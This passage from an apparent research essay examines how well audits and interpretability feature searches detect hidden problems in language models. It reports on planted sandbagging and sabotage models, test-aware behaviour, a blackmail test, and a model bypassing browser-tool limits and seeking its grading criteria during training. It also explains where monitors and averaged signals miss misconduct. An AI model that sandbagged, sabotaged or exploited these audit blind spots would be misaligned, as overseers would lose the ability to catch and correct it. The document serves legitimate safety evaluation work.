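Tools can also distract an agent from a method that would have worked. Petri runs conversations designed to reveal misconduct, and its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Their detection of the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37 of 64 runs, although they were better at finding deference to users. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misconduct it did not engage in, and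 the agent then investigated the false confession.

An agent can have good evidence of a behaviour and still not know what to test. When auditing the model that cheats on programming problems, the agent saw relevant latents but did not think of giving the target an impossible problem and checking whether its solution was genuine. Petri's plain-English summaries also directly described another model becoming drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on, but agents called this sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

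Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a more capable agent might close some of this gap. But the gap also appears with a later tool that produces full sentences about the model's behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours, all built from the same base model, to train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The add-on described the planted behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models, or 89 per cent, but an agent using it succeeded in only 59 per cent of runs.

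Shenoy and colleagues compare that 59 per cent with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. The 53 per cent predates the 58.0 per cent in the table, so their lead may be smaller than it looks. The result also may not carry over to other models with planted behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried introspection adapters on seven other planted behaviours. The adapters missed some completely, consistently reporting wrong behaviours instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński were proposing a competing method, but their result is still a reason not to treat a tool's score on one collection as its general detection rate.

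### The sandbagging games

*AuditBench* has no harmless models, so it cannot show whether an auditor would also flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, includes harmless models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests. Of the two that were, Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on computer-security challenges. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

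The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, prompt the models and use probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. It estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
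| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified only one model correctly. It cleared Cedar, a sandbagging model, and rejected every harmless one, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it classified two correctly. It caught Cedar by training the model on a single correct demonstration, after which Cedar's scores rose sharply, but it became less suspicious of Oak, which it had flagged earlier.

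The blue team detected one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, a detection rate of 50 per cent. This is higher than many of the rates in *AuditBench*, but in the first phase the team also flagged all three harmless models, so only one of its five verdicts was correct. Its overall verdict on Oak was right, but partly for the wrong reason. The team was most suspicious of Oak's performance on a set of reasoning tasks, where Oak was not sandbagging, and somewhat less suspicious of its performance on the security challenges, where it was.

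The researchers said that ten models across a trial game and the main game were too few to estimate a detection rate. The games also don't measure the miss rate of a feature search, because the blue team did not use SAEs. When the researchers tried SAEs later, they disagreed about how useful SAEs would have been. Latents for programming errors and hedging tended to appear more among the most active latents in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama model, which supports using SAEs. However, the refusal latent that could have been mistaken for a sign of sandbagging was the most active latent on the tests in the original model, which was not sandbagging. The clearest signal for Cedar also came from comparing it with the original model and an unlocked version of Cedar, which the blue team could not access under the game's rules.

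Shenoy and colleagues later found a weak signal with their adapter, which produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses from Cedar and Oak, compared with 15.8 per cent of responses from *AuditBench* models that do not sandbag. An auditor who relied on one response would miss the sandbagging about two-thirds of the time.

### Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide from an audit. Two harmless versions served as controls.

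An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 scenarios. A human researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent and each harmless model a probability below 50 per cent.

The agent's summary report and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the evidence for the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but left it out when it combined thousands of notes into one report. The averages hid the evidence because a few high scores barely change them. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for misconduct instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including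 those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

A developer whose audit summary reports no problems should also ask for the most suspicious individual transcripts. The same applies to a feature search, where an average over a whole test set could hide a latent that fires strongly on a few tokens.

The comparison models made the saboteurs harder to detect, because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out easily beside the released Sonnet 4.5. In other respects the test was easy, because the saboteurs sometimes acted openly and some of the sabotage spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to trigger it. The researchers expect much more difficulty with a model whose sabotage always looks like an honest mistake. With only three saboteurs,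 a perfect score is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37 per cent.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find than real ones?

A miss rate measured on models with planted behaviours is useful to a developer only if it is similar to the miss rate for problems that nobody planted. The two rates may differ, partly because planting a behaviour by training on a narrow subject can leave an unusually clear trace.

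Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 planted models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, subtracted the original's activations from the planted model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. If $\mathbf{h}^{\text{planted}}_j$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_j$ are the two activations at token $j$, the result is

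$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{h}^{\text{planted}}_j - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_j\big].$$

Averaging removes what is specific to each passage and keeps what the training added to all of them. When the researchers translated this difference into words, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced "Culinary", although the passages had not been chosen for any connection with cooking. An agent given such results was more than twice as good as chat-only agents at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

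Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to a subject shared by all their training examples. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. Such a trace may explain why latents about AI governance appeared in *AuditBench* on questions unrelated to legislation. A problem that emerged gradually during broad training might leave no such constant signal, which would leave the SAE tool even less to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may make their models easier to audit than real ones.

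Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described two planted behaviours in 22 and 26 per cent of responses when the researchers added each behaviour after training the adapter. The rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent when the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter. The second situation is closer to that of a developer looking for a problem that has been in the model all along.

Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some planted models had lost much of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 small models with a gentler method and compared how well auditing tools recovered the planted rule before and after. Results from the logit lens, which translates a middle-layer activation directly into likely next words, improved most for the models whose general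 abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on models with higher general-knowledge scores (correlation 0.76). These are correlations in models with only 1 or 2 billion parameters, but they suggest that an auditor may sometimes fail on a planted model because the training damaged it.

The sandbagging models raise a similar uncertainty because the red team trained them directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about when to do it. A real model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal more in its chain of thought, or it might resist detection more flexibly. The miss rate for planted models could therefore be too high or too low for real problems, and there is no known correction factor. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* also provides evidence that models trying to conceal something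 can mislead both audits that rely on conversation and audits that read activations.

### Running a planted-model test

A developer can still learn a lot by testing its own audit on versions of the model it intends to release with planted behaviours. It should settle on the dictionary, labels, prompts and cut-offs before planting anything. An SAE trained on the planting documents may contain latents it would lack in a real audit, as the earlier comparison of two dictionaries for the reward-model game showed. *AuditBench* settled on its dictionary independently of the planting, by using an SAE that Goodfire trained on the original Llama model, but it tuned the cut-offs on 12 of the 56 models.

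Each behaviour should be planted in several ways, since the results from one training method can be far too optimistic. The developer then has to check that the behaviour appears when it should, that it does not appear on matched prompts without the trigger, and that the training has not obviously damaged the model. For example, about 11 per cent of the KTO training examples in an early version of *AuditBench* ended with a user message by mistake, and some models learned to invent the user's replies. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst case, the share of responses with invented replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent.

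Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on demonstrations alone, then blending the planted model with the original. If $W_0$ contains the original model's weights and $W_1$ the planted model's, the blend is

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1,$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the behaviour. The developer could also use this to measure how detection falls as a behaviour becomes fainter. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without checking the effect, because it sometimes damaged the model, even though Minder and colleagues found that unrelated data reduces the traces. The developer may have to try both and measure the result.

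Control models should go through similar training, with harmless habits in place of the planted problem. Otherwise an auditor could do well just by noticing that someone had fine-tuned the model. In the sandbagging games, a harmless model could not lose more than 5 percentage points on any test, and a referee checked that nothing about it looked malicious.

The auditor should not know which or how many models are controls, and it must be allowed to answer "no problem found". It should give a probability and supporting evidence for each verdict. In the sandbagging games, the blue team could win only if a referee rated its evidence at least 4 out of 7 for clarity, which guards against lucky guesses. If the auditor is a language model, the developer should check that the auditor's training data did not include a description of the planted behaviours.

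After revealing the answers, the developer can trace each miss to the first of the six conditions for a detection that failed.

| Condition | How to check it after a miss |
|---|---|
| The test inputs bring out the computation | Look for the behaviour in the audit's transcripts, then compare activations on those inputs with known instances |
| The layer carries it | Train a probe at that layer on known instances and matched controls |
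| The dictionary has a latent for it | Search for a latent that separates the same two groups |
| The latent passes the cut-offs | Count how often it reached the auditor on inputs that brought out the behaviour |
| The label leads the auditor to it | Show the label to someone who does not know the behaviour and ask what they would test |
| The auditor draws the right conclusion | Read the auditor's log for evidence that it saw and did not pursue |

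Suppose a developer audits 40 models with planted behaviours and misses the behaviour in 24. In 12 of these, the inputs never brought out the behaviour. The other misses came from the choice of layer (1), the lack of a latent for the behaviour (3), the cut-offs (4), the label (1) and the auditor's judgement (3). Perfect labels would raise the detection rate from 40 to at most 42.5 per cent. Better inputs could raise it to as much as 70 per cent, although some of the 12 models would probably then fail at a later condition. The developer should therefore repeat the test after each change, with behaviours it did not use to choose the change.

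## How much confidence a clean report can justify

To estimate how likely it is that a model with a clean report has a problem, a developer needs to know the audit's detection rate, how likely a problem was before the audit, and how often harmless models get clean reports.

### The chance of a problem after a clean report

Let $p$ be the chance, before the audit, that the model has the problem. Let $s$ be the detection rate and $c$ the chance that a harmless model gets a clean report. A clean report can come about in two ways. Either the model has the problem and the audit misses it, which has probability $p(1-s)$, or the model is harmless and the audit clears it, which has probability $(1-p)c$. The chance of a problem after a clean report is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

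$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)\,c}.$$

Suppose a developer audits 10,000 models, 5 per cent of which have a problem, and the audit never flags a harmless one ($c = 1$). Sheshadri and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 22.2 per cent on their hardest group of planted models. At that rate, the audit clears 389 of the 500 problem models and all 9,500 harmless ones, so 3.9 per cent of the 9,889 clean reports are wrong. At the 51.3 per cent they measured on their easiest group, 2.5 per cent of clean reports are wrong. These rates are only illustrative, because a miss in *AuditBench* is not always a clean report.

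The calculation is simpler in odds. Odds are the chance of a problem divided by the chance of no problem, so 5 per cent is 1 to 19. A clean report multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on the audit:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-s}{c}.$$

With $c = 1$, the factor is 0.78 for the lower detection rate and 0.49 for the higher one. An audit has to detect at least 90 per cent of problem models to cut the odds of a problem to a tenth of the prior odds. The table shows the chance of a problem after a clean report for several priors, again with $c = 1$.

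| Chance before the audit | $s$ = 22.2% | $s$ = 51.3% | $s$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 32.8% | 4.8% |

At the two *AuditBench* rates, the prior matters more than the audit. A developer who starts with a prior of 20 per cent and gets a clean report from the better of these two audits should still be more worried than one who starts with a prior of 5 per cent and runs no audit.

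### False alarms weaken clean reports

Flagging harmless models also makes an audit's clean reports less reassuring, because a smaller share of them come from harmless models. If $c$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the 3.9 per cent in the example rises to 4.4 per cent and the 2.5 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If $c$ falls to $1-s$, problem models and harmless ones are equally likely to get clean reports, so a clean report gives no evidence about which kind a model is.

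Below that point, a clean report makes it more likely that the model is unsafe. In the first phase of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the blue team cleared only one model, and that model was sandbagging. However, only three models were harmless, and clearing none of them is compatible with a true $c$ as high as 63 per cent.

Developers therefore need to measure $s$ and $c$ together, at the same cut-off. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) does this for agents that try to tell malicious fine-tuning from harmless. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of the malicious cases at a cut-off that flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, giving a factor of 0.44. A cut-off that flagged 5 per cent of the harmless ones raised detection to 60.1 per cent but improved the factor only to 0.42. At a cut-off strict enough to avoid all false alarms, detection fell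 to 6.2 per cent, so a clean report would have been almost no evidence that the fine-tuning was harmless. These agents could read the training data, so their rates may not apply to audits without that access.

### Why repeating an audit stops helping

A developer who runs the audit five times and gets five clean reports can multiply the odds by the factor five times only if a miss on one run does not make a miss on the next more likely. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses the same odds formula for forecasting, and multiplies the factors only on the general condition that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome.

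Repeated feature searches are not independent of each other. If the second run uses the same prompts, layer, dictionary, cut-offs and labels, five of the six conditions for a detection come out exactly as before, and only the agent's judgement can change.

Suppose the dictionary can reveal only half of all problems, and each run catches 80 per cent of those. One run then detects 40 per cent of problem models. If the prior probability of a problem is 5 per cent and there are no false alarms, clean reports lower it as follows.

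| Clean runs | Actual chance of a problem | Chance if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 0.0002% |

After five clean runs, a developer who treats the runs as independent underestimates the chance of a problem by a factor of about six.

In general, let $u$ be the share of problems that the dictionary cannot show and $q$ the chance that a run misses one that it can show. The probability that $k$ runs all miss a problem is

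$$u + (1-u)\,q^k.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, but the first does not change. However many runs come back clean, the odds of a problem stay above the prior odds multiplied by $u$. In the example, this lower limit is $0.5 \times 1/19$, or a 2.6 per cent chance of a problem.

False alarms do not change the floor. The audit cannot distinguish a model whose problem is invisible to the dictionary from a harmless one, so both get $k$ clean reports with probability $c^k$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $c^k$ and leaves $u$.

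Different runs can have a strong tendency to miss the same problems, even when no problem is completely invisible. In *AuditBench*, agents that could only chat with the model found the concern for animal welfare in 94 per cent of runs, but the scepticism about AI regulation in only 6 per cent of runs on one model. If these two behaviours were equally common, the average detection rate would be 50 per cent, and a developer who knew only the average would expect five runs to miss 3 per cent of problems ($0.5^5$). The true miss rate would be 36 per cent, because five runs would nearly always find the first behaviour but would miss the second 72 per cent of the time. It would take about 50 runs to bring the chance of missing the second behaviour down to 4 per cent.

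Engineers faced this problem long before AI audits. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) draw on reliability engineering to derive the same formula for AI auditors that share components, such as the underlying model, with the system they audit. Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the "beta factor". In the example above, it is $0.5/0.6$, or 83 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. A later theory attributed this to the difficulty of the inputs, since separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

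Using a different language model as the auditing agent may therefore help less than a developer hopes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine language-model judges from seven model families, which together carried about as much information as two independent ones. They estimate the effective number of auditors as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two auditors' misses. Nine judges worth two implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.3. This formula describes how much the panel's average verdict varies. To find the chance that every auditor misses, a developer needs the formula with the floor.

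### When a second tool lowers the floor

A second tool lowers the floor on the miss rate only if it can find problems that the dictionary cannot show. If it finds a share $r$ of them, the floor falls from $u$ to $u(1-r)$. In the example, a tool that finds half of them lowers the chance of a problem from 2.6 to 1.3 per cent.

A tool's overall detection rate can be a misleading guide to how much it would add to the audit. Suppose one candidate finds 50 per cent of all problems, but only those the dictionary already shows. Adding it leaves the floor on the miss rate at 50 per cent. Another candidate finds only 20 per cent of all problems, but the dictionary shows none of them. Adding it lowers the floor to 30 per cent, and the chance of a problem after a clean report to 1.6 per cent. The developer should add the second tool, although a ranking by detection rate would put it last.

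If a second tool's misses were independent of the first's, adding even a poor tool would reduce misses more than repeating the first search. One feature search misses 60 per cent of problems in the example, and adding a different tool with miss rate $m$ would reduce that to $0.6m$. This is below the 50 per cent floor for repeated searches whenever the second tool detects more than about 17 per cent of problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar argument for a single auditor that shares no components with the audited system. However, they warn that their model assumes zero correlation, and that reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases.

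In *AuditBench*, no tool that reads or alters activations helped the auditing agent find a model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the agent instead had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

A second tool can also raise false alarms. In the sandbagging games, training on one correct demonstration exposed Cedar, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a jump in performance was weak evidence of sandbagging. However, the training restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, so the researchers recommend that developers use it to remove possible sandbagging even if they haven't detected any. This lowers $p$ directly, even without a better audit.

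So far, researchers have mostly relied on judgement to say whether interpretability tools fail on different problems from other safety methods. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* why this matters. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, they all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai then assessed which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making models safe. The common methods that train on feedback shared most of their weaknesses. Representation engineering, which reads and changes concepts in a model's activations, was vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions.

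That supports adding an interpretability tool to a behavioural audit. But one of those two conditions is that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims, which is close to what a search for deception is meant to find. Dung and Mai reached these ratings by argument, without measurements, and left safety evaluations out of their comparison.

### How precisely planted models measure the detection rate

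So far the examples have treated $s$ as known. A developer has to estimate it from a limited number of planted models, and even a perfect score leaves room for misses. If the true miss rate is $m$, an audit finds all of $N$ independent planted problems with probability $(1-m)^N$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

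For 56 planted models, the bound is about 5 per cent. A single miss would raise it to about 8 per cent.

The formula requires the planted models to be independent, but the 56 models in *AuditBench* are not, because each of its 14 behaviours appears in four models. An audit that can find a behaviour in one model is more likely to find it in the other three. Whether two models count as independent tests depends on why the audit misses behaviours.

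| What decides whether the audit misses | Independent tests | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The individual model | 56 | 5% |
| The behaviour | 14 | 19% |
| The way of planting and hiding it | 4 | 53% |
| The base model | 1 | 95% |

The truth is probably a mixture, since both the behaviour and the training method strongly affected detection. A developer who wants a tighter bound should therefore plant new behaviours in new ways instead of making more copies of the same ones. Bounding the miss rate below 1 per cent would take 299 independent problems with no misses, and below 0.1 per cent would take 2,995.

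*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same bound for false alarms in detecting AI-written text, and gives two warnings that apply here. Test items with a shared origin can invalidate the bound, and the bound is not a probability statement about the true rate. A miss rate of 19 per cent is only the highest that a perfect score on 14 behaviours does not rule out at this confidence level.

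For a single audit, the miss rate in the formula for a clean report should be an average, weighted by how plausible each value is. If every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally plausible before testing, the average after $N$ successes and no misses is $1/(N+2)$. This is 1.7 per cent for 56 independent tests and 6.3 per cent for 14. With a prior of 5 per cent and no false alarms, the chance of a problem after a clean report would then be 0.09 or 0.33 per cent. Using the upper bounds on the miss rate instead gives 0.3 or 1.0 per cent, and is safer if the developer cannot defend a starting assumption about the miss rate.

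### What planted tests cannot settle

A developer can't determine $p$, the chance that a model has a problem, by testing the audit on models with planted problems, no matter how many it tests. Those tests show how the audit behaves when a problem is present. The developer could estimate $p$ from past models, but the record would include only the problems that someone discovered.

Reliability engineers face similar disputes over safety-critical software, and some avoid choosing a single prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 90 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below some target, and then reports the most pessimistic conclusion from all the priors that fit those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability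 Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this worst-case reasoning to the chance that software will run without failure.

A simple version works for audits, because the chance of a problem after a clean report rises with $p$ and falls with $s$ and $c$. Suppose a release's reviewers agree only that $p$ is between 1 and 20 per cent, $s$ between 22.2 and 51.3 per cent, and $c$ between 0.9 and 1. The chance of a problem after a clean report is then between 0.5 and 18 per cent. If 18 per cent is too high to release the model, the reviewers know their disagreement matters and can look for evidence to narrow it.

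Salako and Zhao also found that a long run of successes eventually lowers an assessor's confidence in a system if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent and didn't have enough confidence in the system beforehand. Strongly linked outcomes would also produce such a run, so it can strengthen the suspicion that the tests are uninformative. For the same reason, a developer whose audit has cleared a hundred models in a row should wonder whether the audit can flag anything. Testing the audit on planted models is a direct way to find out.

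A measured detection rate can also go out of date. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), an audit with an unknown detection rate gives only an upper bound on how aligned a system is, and the audited figure can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. Suppose the share of a developer's models with a problem doubles from 5 to 10 per cent while the detection rate halves from 50 to 25 per cent. The audit still flags 2.5 per cent of models, but the share of clean reports that are wrong triples from 2.6 to 7.7 per cent. Developers also have commercial reasons to build some abilities that would help a model evade an audit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this concern about Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, and asks that such arguments include the observation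 that would invalidate them.

Real problems may also be unlike any the developer planted. Suppose 90 per cent of real problems resemble the planted ones, and the audit catches all of these but misses the rest. If the prior probability of a problem is 5 per cent, a clean report still leaves a chance of about 0.5 per cent. Planting more problems of the familiar kinds would not lower this figure, and the 90 per cent is a guess about problems nobody has seen.

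### Is high confidence possible in principle?

Suppose a developer wants the chance of a problem after a clean report to be at most 0.1 per cent. If the prior probability of a problem is 5 per cent and the audit raises no false alarms, it must miss no more than 1.9 per cent of problems. To demonstrate this, the audit would have to find every one of nearly 160 independent planted problems. If the prior is 20 per cent, the audit could miss only 0.4 per cent of problems, and would have to find all of about 750 planted ones.

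A single feature search is unlikely to reach a detection rate of 98.1 per cent, because detection depends on six conditions all holding, and each would have to hold about 99.7 per cent of the time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same difficulty in a fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment had seven parts, and 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. They leave open whether developers can reach the much higher confidence needed for catastrophic risks, and suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

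The best argument that high confidence is possible starts from the developer's access to the model. A developer can read every activation and weight, rerun the model repeatedly, search the training data and plant hundreds of problems. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, describes an argument he used to accept, that a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. On this view, the blind spots of today's dictionaries are engineering problems, and tools with different blind spots can detect problems that the others miss. Three tools that each detect 75 per cent of problems, with independent misses, would together miss 1.6 per cent. A clean report from all three would then lower the probability of a problem from 5 per cent to below 0.1 per cent.

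Nanda now rejects the claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The calculation also depends on how many problems all three tools miss. If they all miss the same 10 per cent of problems, the chance of a problem cannot fall below 0.5 per cent, even if they catch all the others.

The best case against high confidence in a clean report starts with problems that no practical set of tests would reveal. A trigger of ten words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10^{40}$ possible forms, so the auditor would have to find it in the weights or the training data. Dung and Mai also cite Arvan's argument that perfect alignment and interpretability are provably impossible, and they add that no technique can be arbitrarily reliable because people and hardware are fallible. These points rule out certainty, but a developer may want only 99.9 per cent confidence.

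Problems that nobody has thought to plant are a more serious obstacle. To reach 0.1 per cent in the example, the developer would have to know that undetectable problems of unfamiliar kinds make up less than 1.9 per cent of all real problems. The developer could improve the estimate by having an independent team plant surprising problems and by recording faults found after a clean report. But the team can plant only problems that people can imagine, and the record would omit any deception that was never discovered. High confidence therefore looks achievable for particular kinds of problem that developers can plant in varied ways, but not, with present methods, for the claim that a model contains no deception of any kind.

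## What developers claim from feature searches and how far views differ

The most ambitious hope for a feature search is that developers could list every feature in a model and show that none is dangerous, which researchers call enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues, who set out the reasoning in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted a way to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. With a complete list, a developer could make claims about all of a model's features instead of only those someone had examined. An auditor could also read through the list without knowing in advance what to look for.

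The argument depends on the list having no important gaps. If a model used a million concepts, one of them dangerous, and the dictionary had latents for a random 999,000 of them, the chance of missing the dangerous concept would be only 1 in 1,000. But SAEs tend to miss the rarest concepts, and a concept that a model uses only when it deceives someone could easily be among them. Real dictionaries also have far larger gaps, as the test of London boroughs on Claude 3 Sonnet showed.

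Elhage and colleagues recognised that even a complete list of features would not be enough, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception, so its list will include features for it. They suggested that developers might instead show that these features play no part in certain computations, which requires knowing how features affect each other and the output. Developers have made much narrower claims, usually about the latents that changed most during training or that fired during particular episodes.

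### Features that changed during training

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran an early version and the final version on the same material, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, and ranked the latents by how much this average differed between the two versions.

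On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations had increased most. On one set of tests, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet's recognition of artificial scenarios had become more prominent during training.

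The researchers then suppressed these latents to see whether the recognition affected behaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a model on private user data marked off limits. With the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Even under the worst setting, Sonnet 4.5 showed no more misaligned behaviour than two earlier Claude models.

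Anthropic also reported that the comparison of the two versions revealed no latents related to deception or secrecy. It warned that the experiments were "far from airtight" and could not rule out deception.

The method would also miss a deception latent that was equally active in both versions, because it lists only changes. Averaging favours latents that change slightly on many tokens over those that change sharply on a few. If a deception latent rises from 0 to 10 on 5 tokens of a 5,000-token transcript, its average rises by 0.01. A formatting latent that rises by 0.1 on every token has an average increase ten times as large. The published rankings include many formatting latents, such as one for colons after field names.

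Test recognition also weakens the claim of absence. On 100 test prompts, the final Sonnet said more than 80 per cent of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. A deceptive model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well, so the computation the auditors were looking for might never run. The steering experiments partly address this problem. When the researchers suppressed the recognition, Sonnet mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions and seldom pursued harmful goals of its own.

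Later results suggest that such steering only partly convinces a model that a scenario is real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model can commit blackmail. Steering almost eliminated the model's statements about being tested, but an activation oracle still found signs of test awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts.

For Opus 4.6, researchers also inspected the latents that changed most between several points in post-training. Latents for AIs in science fiction became less active on misalignment tests, and latents for factual accuracy became more active in training that rewarded honesty. Anthropic "did not observe any particularly concerning patterns". This claim is milder than the one about Sonnet, but it depends on what the researchers considered concerning. The researchers also saw a latent for spiritual and metaphysical content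 become more active on a wide range of tests, and offered no explanation.

In its account of this comparison, Anthropic did not report the dictionary's size, its reconstruction error or the feature recall of any latent, so readers cannot estimate how likely a worrying latent would have been to appear. Anthropic also did not repeat its earlier warning there.

### Monitoring training transcripts

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. *Section 4b*, an independent summary of part of the model's system card, describes how the company used the SAE to monitor training. The researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception, distress, awareness of tests and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a chosen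 latent reached the 99th percentile of activation. They then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

A "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched a file system for its grading criteria. Latents for snooping and for bypassing security fired while it got around the limits of its browser tools to run other commands. The features did lead to findings about misconduct, because the researchers used activations to choose which transcripts to examine. But someone reading the same transcripts could also have seen these actions, and *Section 4b* does not report how many of the episodes other monitoring had missed.

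A percentile cut-off is useful for finding examples but not for showing that there are none. If the percentile is calculated over the monitored transcripts, each latent flags 1 per cent of them, or 1,000 in a sample of 100,000, however harmful the model is. If 3,000 of those transcripts contained manipulation, the "manipulation" latent would miss at least 2,000. The monitoring also covers only concepts that someone chose and for which the dictionary has a latent.

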